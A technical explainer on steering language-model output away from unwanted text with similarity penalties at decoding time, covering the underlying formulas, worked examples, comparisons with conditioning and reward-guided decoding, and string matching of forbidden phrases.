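# Steering language models away from unwanted text with similarity penalties at decoding time

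## How a language model picks its next token, and where a penalty acts

A large language model is a program that continues text. From the text so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment. A second, much simpler program picks one fragment and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this picking step "decoding". A similarity penalty changes the second program and leaves the model as it was. Someone supplies negative examples, meaning text that the output should not resemble. At every step, the program compares the likely continuations with these examples and makes the closest ones less probable. Developers have built such penalties to keep chatbots away from dangerous subjects and to stop story generators from producing nearly the same story each time.

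### From text to probabilities

The fragments are tokens, which are whole common words or pieces of rarer ones. Vocabularies usually hold between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), which gives the example of "cryptocurrency" splitting into "crypt", "ocur" and "rency". A program that penalizes the token "crypt" to keep horror out of a story therefore also penalizes the start of "cryptocurrency".

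The model gives each token a raw score, the logit. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out where it comes from. The network compresses the whole context into one vector h, each token v in the vocabulary has a vector u of its own, and the logit z(v) is the inner product of the two. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

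P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)), where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit in this formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a penalty has an effect only if it lowers some logits more than others. If all the candidates are equally close to the negative examples, the penalty does nothing. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so a finite reduction (a soft penalty) makes a token less likely but still possible. To rule a token out at a given step (a hard ban), the program has to set its logit to minus infinity.

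For example, the operator of a story generator might want no horror. The story so far ends "Mara lifted the lid of the trunk and found a", and the most probable next tokens are "corpse", "letter", "lantern" and "kitten", with logits of 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0. All the numbers in this example are invented. If these four tokens were the whole vocabulary, softmax would give them probabilities of 47%, 29%, 17% and 6%.

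### Choosing one token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "corpse". It takes little compute and gives the same output for the same prompt, but it works badly for prose. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that 43% of the short word sequences in one model's greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

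Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to its probability. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, each as long as that token's probability. Tens of thousands of these pieces are tiny, but their lengths add up. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the line, the chance of missing all of them over 500 throws is 0.97 to the power 500, about one in four million. Once a bad token is in the text, it also influences the tokens that follow.

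Decoders narrow the vocabulary to a set of candidate tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, however their probabilities are spread. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the set shrinks when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens and grows when it is spread over many. With p at 0.9, the candidates for the trunk sentence include "corpse", "letter" and "lantern" but not "kitten", so a penalty applied afterwards cannot promote "kitten", the least frightening option.

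The program divides every logit by the temperature, T, before applying softmax. At T = 0.5, the probability of "corpse" rises to 66% and that of "kitten" falls to 1%; at T = 2, they are 36% and 13%. If the program subtracts a penalty before this division, the penalty is divided by T too, so at T = 0.5 it is twice as large as at T = 1.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the extensions with the highest probability over the whole sequence so far. This suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open-ended writing, the most probable sequence tends to be short, bland or repetitive, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026.

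Decoding by sampling first transforms the token probabilities, then draws a token from the result. A similarity penalty is part of the first step. It lowers the probabilities of some tokens before the draw, and the rule for drawing a token can stay the same.

### Measuring closeness

To decide which candidates to make less likely, the program uses a similarity score, s(v), which measures how close the text would be to the negative examples if candidate v were added. Matching letters is enough to detect phrases on a forbidden list, but programs compare vectors to detect similar meaning.

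A hidden state is the vector that the language model computes for one token in its context, usually with between a thousand and ten thousand coordinates. "Trunk" has different hidden states in a story about elephants and a story about an attic. A sentence embedding is a vector for a whole stretch of text, and usually comes from a separate, smaller model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. That training determines which texts count as similar. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on paraphrases, which may not place a question near its correct answer because their wording differs so much. A description such as "ghosts and murder" differs from a page of a ghost story in much the same way, so anyone building a penalty should test the embedding model on pairs of descriptions and passages.

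The usual measure for both sorts of vector is cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 2), the inner product is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and both vectors have length √5, so the cosine is 4/(√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change the cosine.

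Whether a cosine similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the embedding model. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared scores from six models with human ratings of sentence pairs on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one model and 0.189 under another. A cut-off at 0.8 accepted between 17.5% and 84.5% of the test pairs, depending on the model. All six still ranked the pairs in roughly the right order, with rank correlations against the human ratings of 0.81 to 0.86. These results favour using similarity to find the closest candidates over borrowing a fixed threshold from another system. Ranking may be less reliable at a single decoding step, though, because the candidates differ by only one token, a much finer distinction than most benchmark pairs contain.

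In some models, hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, so every pair has a high cosine similarity and the measure separates almost nothing. Roitman treats this as a general hazard of pretrained models. Su and Collier (2022) disagree in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*. They checked 38 models across 16 languages and found clear crowding only in the small and medium English versions of GPT-2. The check is simple enough for anyone relying on hidden states to repeat on their own model.

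### The procedure in four steps

At every position in the text, the program does the following:

1. It takes the likely candidates from the model.
2. It scores each one against the negative examples, as if that candidate already stood at the end of the text.
3. It lowers the scores of the closest. In practice every candidate usually loses an amount proportional to its similarity.
4. It chooses a token by the usual rule, adds it to the text and starts again.

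In the trunk story, the operator has written one negative example, "ghosts, murder and dead bodies". The program keeps all four candidates, appends each to the sentence, embeds the four texts and calculates the cosine similarity of each to the negative example. It then subtracts λ·s(v) from each logit, with the penalty strength λ set to 5, and applies softmax again.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | s(v) | Logit after penalty | New probability |
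|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corpse | 3.0 | 47% | 0.62 | −0.10 | 15% |
| letter | 2.5 | 29% | 0.31 | 0.95 | 44% |
| lantern | 2.0 | 17% | 0.35 | 0.25 | 22% |
| kitten | 1.0 | 6% | 0.18 | 0.10 | 19% |

Greedy decoding now picks "letter", but sampling still picks "corpse" 15% of the time. The gaps in similarity in this example are larger than those a real system usually has to work with, because adding one word usually moves the embedding of a long passage only slightly.

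Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this in *DIESEL*. They gave Llama 3 the titles of horror stories, generated stories with and without their penalty, and had a second model compare the two for horror. The penalty made the story milder in 38% of cases. This is a hard test because the titles themselves call for horror, but the penalty still fell well short of keeping horror out.

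Scoring adds computation because the program needs a new vector for every candidate at every position. Candidate sets therefore stay small, and Ganon and colleagues used five. With so few, most of the candidates may be bad, leaving little to promote in their place. The loop also can't go back, so a token that looks harmless when chosen can turn out, a few words later, to have begun something unwanted. Ganon and colleagues acknowledge this and mention beam search as a possible remedy, though it would require significantly more computation.

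Similarity penalties were used to reduce repetition before they were used against unwanted topics. Contrastive search, a method from 2022, penalises each candidate token by the highest cosine similarity between its hidden state and those of the tokens already in the text. Using GPT-2-large without retraining it, Su and Collier measured a diversity score of 92.5% for contrastive search and 5.4% for greedy decoding.

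### Other ways to keep text out

The operator could also write "no horror" in the prompt, which leaves decoding unchanged and relies on the model to comply. A filter inspects finished text and can only block or replace it. Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden states during the computation, which changes the logits computed from them. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classes this method separately from decoding. Training on negative examples changes the model's weights, which affects every later output.

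Unlikelihood training, from 2019, is an early version of that last approach. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Welleck and colleagues added a loss of −log(1 − P(c)) for each token c they wanted to make rarer, mostly tokens that had already appeared in the context. The loss is 0.63 when P(c) is 0.47 and only 0.06 when P(c) is 0.06, so training can reduce it by making c less likely. They objected to fixes at the decoding stage because these leave the model's faulty probabilities in place. That objection also applies to similarity penalties, but the operator of a penalty can change the negative examples in a minute without retraining the model.

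Prompting takes almost no effort, so a penalty is worth building only if it works better. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) opens with the example that models often reply "Paris" when asked for the capital of France without the word "Paris". Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a forbidden concept rebounds immediately after the instruction not to mention it, and more strongly when long or topically related text follows. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that after such an instruction, the concept is far more recoverable from the model's internal vectors than if it had never been mentioned, but less recoverable than after a plain mention. The instruction therefore seems to help somewhat, but it has to name the unwanted thing, whereas a penalty's negative examples need never enter the model's context.

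*Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (Park, Yang and Jung, 2025) compares its penalty with ordinary decoding methods whose prompts included the earlier stories and an instruction not to resemble them. On one set of prompts with Mistral 7B, none of the ordinary methods scored above 25.25 for diversity, while the penalty reached 65.40. The comparison is imperfect because having the earlier stories in the context may itself have encouraged copying.

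### What the operator can supply

How to measure similarity depends largely on the form of the negative examples. A labelled collection is unusual because it may hold thousands of texts, and the output need not resemble any single one of them. One solution is to train a negative model on the unwanted texts to predict how they would continue. The program then lowers the scores of tokens to which this model assigns a high probability. Wang and colleagues describe one such system, DExperts, which contrasts this "anti-expert" with an expert model for the desired kind of text.

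| Negative examples | In the story generator | Similarity measure |
|---|---|---|
| Listed phrases | "haunted house", "dead body" | String matching: whether the candidate would continue or complete a listed phrase |
| Described topics | "ghosts, murder and dead bodies" | Cosine between the sentence embeddings of the description and of the text with the candidate added |
| Earlier outputs | Horror stories it has already written | Cosine between hidden states, between sentence embeddings, or a mixture of both |
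| Labelled collections | Thousands of stories that readers have marked as horror or not | Probability of the candidate under a negative model |

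## Turning similarity into a penalty: the formulas and their effects

Once every candidate has a similarity score, the program subtracts λ·s(v) from its logit and applies softmax. Subtracting inside an exponential is the same as multiplying outside it, so the penalty multiplies each token's probability by exp(−λ s(v)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

p′(v) = p(v)·exp(−λ s(v)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(w)·exp(−λ s(w)) over all candidates w.

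Here p(v) is the probability before the penalty and p′(v) the probability after it.

### What the exponential rule does

Dividing the formula for one token, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

p′(a) / p′(b) = [p(a) / p(b)]·exp(−λ(s_a − s_b))

The penalty therefore changes the odds between two tokens only through the difference between their similarity scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same effect as scores of 0.6 and 0.1, and an equal penalty on all candidates cancels out.

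If the similarities lie between 0 and 1, every factor exp(−λ s(v)) lies between exp(−λ) and 1. Z is a weighted average of these factors, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it cannot lower a probability. Every token therefore keeps at least exp(−λ) of its original probability, which is 13.5% at λ = 2 and 0.7% at λ = 5. If the similarities are cosines spanning the full range from −1 to 1, this minimum fraction falls to exp(−2λ), which is still above zero.

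Take four candidates and a penalty strength of 2:

| Candidate | Probability | s(v) | Factor | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.34 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.549 | 0.137 | 0.39 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.607 | 0.061 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.670 | 0.034 | 0.10 |

The products add up to Z = 0.353. Greedy decoding now picks the second token instead of the first, but sampling still picks the first about one time in three. The second token's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.39 even though its factor is well below 1, because a token becomes more likely whenever its factor is above the average, Z.

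To lower the first token's probability to 1%, the operator would need a much larger λ. If that token's similarity exceeded every rival's by 0.5, reducing its odds from 1.5:1 to about 0.01:1 would take λ = 10.

If the same four tokens instead have similarities of 0.52, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, and λ stays at 2, the new probabilities are 0.588, 0.255, 0.104 and 0.053, so the penalty changes almost nothing. Real gaps are often this small with long passages. Raising λ to 50 would restore the earlier odds between the first two tokens, but it would also magnify the scorer's errors. A harmless candidate that scored 0.1 too high would have its weight divided by exp(5), or about 148.

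One mathematical reason to prefer the exponential rule to other ways of lowering probabilities is that it gives the best trade-off at each token between expected reward and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as Mudgal, Lee and colleagues proved in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from an old one p. It equals Σ q(v)·log(q(v)/p(v)), which is zero when the two are the same. The same algebra applies if low similarity is the reward. In the first example, the penalty lowers the average similarity from 0.59 to 0.45 at a KL divergence of 0.14, and no other distribution over those four tokens could lower it further without a larger divergence. In their theorem, however, the reward is the expected score of the finished text. A program that scores only the text so far gets the best trade-off for that step,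 which may be a poor one for the whole story.

### A derivation from Bayes' rule

Probability theory offers a second route to the penalty, and Park and colleagues take it for their Avoidance Decoding. Let m(v) be the match probability, meaning the probability that the text matches a negative example once v is added. The program wants the probability of v given that there is no match. By Bayes' rule,

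P(v | no match) = p(v)·(1 − m(v)) / P(no match).

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the exact rule multiplies each probability by 1 − m(v) and rescales. This is equivalent to adding log(1 − m(v)) to each logit. For small m, log(1 − m) is close to −m. Replacing the log term with −λm(v) gives the linear penalty, with the match probability m(v) in place of s(v).

The approximation fails for strong matches, which are the ones the operator cares about most:

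| Match probability | Exact factor, 1 − m | Linear penalty, λ = 1 | Linear penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

At a match of 1, the exact rule bans the token, while the linear rule leaves it 37% of its weight with λ = 1 and 14% with λ = 2. Raising λ does not make the linear rule match the exact one. With λ = 2, the linear rule penalizes tokens more than the exact rule does when the match is below about 0.8, and less when it is above.

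An operator could use log(1 − m) directly, but then a scorer that wrongly returned 1 would ban a good token. A cosine is also not a probability, and its meaning varies between embedding models, so there is no particular justification for putting 1 − 0.8 into Bayes' rule when the cosine is 0.8. The derivation supports lowering the logits of matching tokens, but the operator has to choose λ by testing.

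The multiplication makes more sense when a trained classifier supplies the probability. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) multiply each candidate's probability by a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to have a desired attribute, such as formality. They note that a strength factor would be easy to add, but leave it out because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

### Several negative examples

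With N negative examples, the exact rule multiplies N factors of the form 1 − m, and the linear version adds N penalties. Both treat the matches as independent, an approximation Park and colleagues accept to save computation. Negative examples are rarely independent, though. Suppose the operator supplies twenty horror stories and a candidate token has a match probability of 0.3 with each. The product is 0.7 to the power 20, or about 0.0008, which nearly bans the token. If the stories are close copies of one another, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the right factor is near 0.7.

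Park and colleagues avoid this accumulation by using only the largest penalty. This also keeps the floor at exp(−λ) for any number of examples N, whereas summing lowers it to exp(−Nλ). With a sum, each added example strengthens the penalty, so the operator has to choose λ again whenever the list grows.

The maximum depends only on the closest example. A candidate with a similarity of 0.60 to one story and 0.10 to the other nineteen receives a larger penalty than a candidate with 0.55 to all twenty, although the second is probably more typical of horror. An average would reverse that order, but it would barely penalize a copy of one story that was unlike the rest. The maximum is better suited to avoiding repetition of particular texts, and a sum or average to avoiding what the texts have in common.

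### Logits or probabilities

Subtracting from log-probabilities is equivalent to subtracting from logits, since the two differ by a constant. Contrastive search uses a different rule, subtracting from the probabilities themselves. It multiplies each token's probability by 1 − α, subtracts α times its similarity, and chooses the token with the highest result. With α = 0.5, the four tokens in the first example score −0.10, −0.025, −0.075 and −0.075, so the second token is chosen again. These scores can rank the tokens, but they are not probabilities, so a sampler would need to convert them first.

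The two rules differ most among improbable tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.1% and another 0.001%. The first is a hundred times as likely, but their probabilities differ by only 0.00099, so a similarity difference of 0.001 is enough to reverse their order at α = 0.5. Their logits differ by 4.6, so with λ = 2 no pair of similarities between 0 and 1 can reverse them. A penalty on probabilities therefore needs a small candidate set, or it will promote nonsense tokens because they resemble nothing on the list. A penalty on logits preserves large differences in the model's odds unless λ is large enough to override them.

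### One step and the whole text

Each of these formulas describes a single decoding step, but an operator wants whole stories to be acceptable. Suppose a generator opens half its stories in a cellar and half in a garden. 90% of the cellar stories later include a murder, and none of the garden stories do.

If the operator generated many stories and discarded those with a murder, the remaining stories would follow the model's distribution conditioned on acceptable text. The remaining cellar stories are 5% of the original total and the garden stories 50%, so cellar stories make up 5/55 of what remains, or about 9%. If a program instead bans the murder only when it is about to happen, cellar stories still make up half the total, because their openings have already been written.

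| Story | Model alone | Ban on arrival | Conditioning | Step-by-step penalty, λ = 2 | Whole-text penalty, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellar, murder | 45% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 10% |
| Cellar, no murder | 5% | 50% | 9% | 23% | 8% |
| Garden | 50% | 50% | 91% | 50% | 82% |

The last two columns use a soft penalty, with a similarity of 1 for the token that begins the murder and 0 for everything else. Applying it only at that step leaves murders in 27% of stories. Applying the same factor of exp(−2) to finished stories leaves murders in 10%, because the probability taken from the murder stories can then also go to the garden stories.

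Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) give the general formula for bans in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*. At each step, α is the total probability of the tokens that remain allowed (unrelated to the α in contrastive search). A text's probability under step-by-step banning is its original probability divided by the product of the α values along its path. For the peaceful cellar stories, α is 0.1 at the critical step, so their share rises from 5% to 50%. Banning therefore increases the probability of a path most when it has removed the most probability along that path.

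The distortion can be extreme. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model that writes two letters, each A or B, with all four strings equally likely. Conditioning on avoiding AA should give each of the other three strings a probability of one third, but banning A as the second letter whenever the first is A gives AB a probability of one half. If the model wrote B after A only once in ten thousand times, AB would still get one half, whereas conditioning would give it about one in ten thousand.

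They also tested how this affects prose by asking Mistral 7B for short texts without a given vowel, such as instructions for tying a tie without the letter "i". Four AI researchers rated the results. Banning each offending token as it came up kept the letter out, but the average quality rating was 3.56 out of 5, compared with 4.68 with no ban. When the model had begun a measurement and "inches" was blocked, it would write "unches". In the story generator, banning "corpse" after "found a" could likewise produce a misspelling or a strange synonym, because the sentence already makes a body the likely thing to find.

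Avoiding a vowel is an unusually severe constraint, because the banned tokens are probable at nearly every step. The same researchers tried a milder one, stopping a code model from calling functions that do not exist. The methods gave different outputs on only a fifth of the programming tasks. On those tasks, a 15-billion-parameter model solved 21.4% at the first attempt with no ban, 22.1% when bad calls were blocked as they came up, and 25.9% with a method that could also revise earlier tokens. Blocking removed many of the bad calls, but most of the improvement in working code came from revising the tokens before them.

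Reddy and colleagues found a similar loss when models had to answer mathematics questions in a strict data format. Under step-by-step bans, a one-billion-parameter model got 15.2% of answers both right and correctly formatted. This rose to 39.0% when the model first wrote a free draft and then wrote the formatted answer with the draft in its context. This method is hard to apply to avoiding unwanted text, because a free draft of the cellar story would usually contain the murder, which would then be in the context for the final version.

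### The smallest change that excludes unwanted text

Measuring how far a method distorts the output requires an ideal to compare it with. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) defines this ideal as the distribution that gives every unwanted text a probability of zero and otherwise has the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model. Setting the probabilities of unwanted texts to zero and rescaling the rest produces this distribution, which is the same as conditioning on acceptable text. In the cellar example, conditioning has a KL divergence of log(1/0.55), or 0.60. Banning on arrival excludes the same murders but has a divergence of 1.15.

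The definition requires a yes-or-no decision about each text, whereas a similarity score varies by degree. An operator can still use the definition to test a penalty by checking whether the acceptable texts keep their original proportions to one another. If a horror penalty makes garden stories rarer relative to seaside stories, it has changed the output unnecessarily.

Zhang and colleagues use the definition to train models. They generate outputs from the original model, mark the offending tokens, set their probabilities to zero, rescale the rest, and train a new model to match the result. Where no token is marked, the new model learns to match the original. On a task of replying to online comments, one version of the method cut the share of toxic replies from 8.2% to 1.0%. Its outputs scored 60 for similarity to the original model's, where 100 means identical. A version of unlikelihood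 training scored 37 and left more toxicity.

However, the training target is itself a set of step-by-step bans. In the cellar example, it would remove the murder token but leave the opening at 50%, so it falls short of the whole-text ideal that motivates it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the method may make similar bad words that nobody marked more likely. When one insult's probability is set to zero, rescaling raises the probabilities of the remaining words, including other insults, in the same proportion. The same happens under a similarity penalty if the scorer detects one insult but misses its synonym.

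### Scoring unfinished text

To reproduce conditioning one token at a time, the program would have to multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that the *finished* text will be acceptable if that candidate comes next. In the cellar example, that chance is 0.1 for the cellar and 1 for the garden, and multiplying by these numbers at the first step gives the cellar its correct 9%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that, for bans on ungrammatical output, masking forbidden tokens is not generally the same as conditioning, because the mask contains no information about how likely each path is to lead to an acceptable text.

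A similarity score may contain some of this information already. If "cellar" is closer than "garden" to the description "ghosts, murder and dead bodies", the penalty makes "cellar" less likely even before the text mentions a murder. But the score only measures how closely the text so far resembles the description, so it would miss a cheerful wedding scene that the model usually turns into a massacre.

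Yang and Klein addressed this by cutting each training text at every position and giving each beginning the label of the complete text, so that the classifier learned to predict how texts would turn out. They tested it on 154 lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, each needing a second line with the right metre, a rhyme and a full stop. GPT-2 alone never succeeded, GPT-2 with further training on similar text succeeded 21% of the time, and GPT-2 with the classifier succeeded 44% of the time. In one case, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear", and the model with the classifier chose "pretty" at the eighth, which left room for "clear".

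Scorers made for complete texts may not work during decoding, when the text is unfinished. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only to prefer one complete text to another can assign any score to an unfinished one. In the worst case, it gives every unfinished text a zero and puts the whole reward on the last token, so it cannot steer generation before then. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) likewise rules out off-the-shelf classifiers for this purpose. The proof does not cover sentence-embedding models, which are trained differently, but anyone using one on partial sentences should check that its scores are meaningful.

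In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) built a scorer for unfinished text that needs little enough computation to run at every step. They trained GPT-2 Small on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The model learned to predict a comment's final rating from each of its beginnings, with more weight on the longer ones. During decoding, the program adds λ times the reward to each candidate's logit. If the reward is 1 − s(v), this is equivalent to subtracting λ·s(v), because the extra λ is added to every candidate and cancels.

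When used to steer GPT-2 Large on prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations, the method reduced toxicity more than any other in the comparison, including those that retrained the model. A larger λ reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent. The scorer reads only from left to right, so it can store its work on earlier tokens and process just the new one for each candidate. The added computation then depends on the relative size of the two models. Decoding took 3.4 times the usual computation with GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

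One weakness of a scorer trained on people's comments is that it learns how people would continue a given beginning, and the language model may continue it differently. Mudgal and colleagues showed that training on every beginning of each text leads towards the right quantity when the texts come from the model that the scorer will steer. For the horror penalty, the operator would therefore do better to collect the generator's own stories, label each for horror, and train on their beginnings, though this takes far more work than writing a five-word description.

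The penalty also depends on which ending the scorer predicts for unfinished text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring unfinished text by its *best* possible completion. This makes sense if the program will go on to find that completion. It would be a poor choice for avoiding unwanted text with ordinary sampling, because nearly every opening has some harmless continuation, so an opening that usually leads to unwanted text would score as well as one that rarely does.

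### Looking ahead and going back

Other remedies use extra computation during generation. The simplest is to generate complete texts and discard the bad ones, which reproduces conditioning exactly. In the cellar example, this takes fewer than two attempts on average. But if each token has a 5% chance of introducing something unwanted, only about one 200-token text in 28,000 is acceptable.

When a program can express a rule as a finite set of states and transitions, as it can for a list of forbidden phrases, it can calculate in advance which continuations can still satisfy the rule. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rule with a small statistical model that approximates the language model and estimates how likely each path is to end acceptably. Ordinary step-by-step bans slowed generation by a factor of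 1.08, while this look-ahead slowed it by a factor of 3.1 to 10.2, depending on the size of the small model. On a test of writing database queries, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight texts in progress at once but fell from 59.8% to 56.2% with only one. The method has no obvious way to handle cosine similarity between embeddings, which does not reduce to a manageable set of states.

Keeping several texts in progress can itself be a remedy, called sequential Monte Carlo. After each step, the program weights every partial text by the total probability of its allowed tokens, then draws a new set from these texts in proportion to their weights. If about 500 of 1,000 stories open in a cellar and the ban removes 90% of their next-token probability, each of them gets a weight of 0.1, while the garden stories keep a weight of 1. About one story in eleven in the new set is then a cellar story,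 which is the correct 9%. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun et al., 2025) shows how to estimate these weights without testing every token in the vocabulary, which matters when each test is slow.

For a soft penalty, the corresponding weight is Z, the quantity that the exponential rule divides by. Weighting by Z restores the effect of penalties shared by all candidates, which otherwise cancel out. Suppose every candidate in one partial story has a similarity of 0.8 and every candidate in another has 0.2. With λ = 2, the penalty changes no token probabilities in either story, but Z is 0.20 for the first and 0.67 for the second, so the redraw favours the second by more than three to one. The drawback is the computation spent generating stories that the program later drops.

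A program can also erase tokens it has already generated. When Melcer and colleagues' method finds an error, it lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it, then erases the text back to a point where the revised probabilities would plausibly have led to a different choice. On the missing-vowel task, this raised quality from 3.56 to 4.52, close to the 4.68 of unrestricted text, but took 4.2 times as many calls to the model. An exact method that restarted from the beginning after each error used up its limit of 2,000 calls and often returned only a word or two. Erasing tokens may also help when the scorer is unreliable. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) finds that small errors in scoring partial text can grow during generation, and proves that occasionally erasing tokens can limit this growth under its model of the errors.

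Mudgal and colleagues chose among longer blocks of text. The program generates several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one with the best score and continues from it. This suits sentence embeddings, since twenty new words move the embedding of a passage much more than one does. In their tests, this method needed up to ten times fewer samples to reach the same reward as choosing among complete texts. The model still has to generate every continuation that the program rejects, and the reader has to wait for a whole block before seeing any of it.

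## Avoiding listed phrases by matching strings

A list of forbidden phrases is the easiest kind of negative example to supply. The program needs no embedding model because it can check directly whether a phrase is in the text. The similarity score s(v) can be 1 if the candidate would complete a listed phrase, between 0 and 1 if it would match part of one, and 0 otherwise. Matching is difficult because the program has to apply a list of phrases while choosing individual tokens.

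### Masks and penalties on single tokens

A logit mask bans chosen tokens outright. The *logits process* code in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, masks a one-token word at every step. For a phrase of several tokens, it masks only the last token, and only when the tokens before it match the rest of the phrase.

The common soft penalties were a response to repetition. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives the formula for two of them:

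z′(v) = z(v) − λ_f·c(v) − λ_p·[c(v) > 0]

Here c(v) is the number of times the model has already produced token v, and the square bracket equals 1 if v has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty, λ_f, is deducted for each use, while the presence penalty, λ_p, is deducted only once. With both set to 0.5, a token that has appeared three times loses 2.0 from its logit, which cuts its odds relative to an unused token to 14% of their original value. OpenAI recommends values of 0.1 to 1 for mild effects and warns that values near 2 can noticeably degrade the text. To use the presence penalty on a list, the operator applies the deduction to the listed tokens from the start, rather than after their first use.

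The third standard control, the repetition penalty, divides where the other two subtract. If a token has already appeared, the program changes its logit to

z′(v) = z(v)/θ if z(v) ≥ 0, and z(v)·θ if z(v) < 0,

with θ usually between 1.1 and 1.3. Negative logits need the second rule because dividing them would bring them closer to zero and make the token more likely.

This formula is flawed because adding a constant to every logit changes the penalty, even though it leaves the model's original probabilities unchanged. With θ = 1.3, a logit of 2 falls by 0.46, to 1.54. If all the model's logits were 10 higher, the same token's logit would fall by 2.77, from 12 to 9.23. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, ran five models twice each, once with 5 added to every logit and once with 5 subtracted. With θ = 1.3, between 58%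 and 96% of the tokens chosen by greedy decoding differed between the two runs, while none differed with a presence penalty. The same repetition penalty setting can therefore have different effects in different models.

A repetition penalty can also damage text that has to repeat itself. Hollows asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model for data in JSON, a format full of brackets, commas and quotation marks. The share of valid outputs fell from 97% with no penalty to 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3, because the penalty made the required punctuation less likely. A list of forbidden phrases avoids this problem unless the program penalizes the ordinary tokens in those phrases everywhere they occur.

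One fix is to multiply the log-probabilities instead of the logits, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them. This raises each penalized probability to the power θ, which barely changes a probability close to 1. Suppose a model has memorized a forbidden passage and gives its next word a probability of 0.99, with the runner-up at 0.005. For greedy decoding to switch to the runner-up, θ would have to exceed log(0.005)/log(0.99), or about 527. Subtracting 5.3 from the forbidden word's logit also causes the switch, so subtraction is the better choice for a list of forbidden phrases.

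Strong penalties can also cut texts short. The token that ends the text has not appeared before, so it gains probability whenever the program penalizes the others. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) found this problem in *Penalty Decoding* when they used a repetition penalty with GPT-2 XL. They limited the penalty to the most recent 100 tokens and made the ending token less likely early on, which raised the average length from 86 to 94. Comparing output lengths with and without the penalty can show whether penalizing a long list causes the same problem.

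### Why the program should check the decoded text

Tokens often include the space before a word. OpenAI's example, "ChatGPT is great!", splits into "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The token " great" is different from "great" without the space, so masking one leaves the other available. Capitalized and plural forms may also need their own entries.

The same string can also come from different sequences of tokens. Suppose a model usually writes "haunted house" as " haunted" and " house", but its vocabulary also contains " h" and "ouse". If a mask blocks " house" after " haunted", the model can still complete the forbidden phrase with " h" and "ouse", because that token sequence isn't on the list. The mask makes this more likely, since removing " house" raises the probability of every other token, including " h".

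Comparing characters is safer than comparing tokens. After each new token, the program converts the recent tokens back to text, lowercases it, reduces runs of spaces to one, and searches for the listed phrases. It should also check for word boundaries, or a ban on "cat" will match "education". Sometimes it must wait for one more token to do this, because "cat" may be the start of "catalogue".

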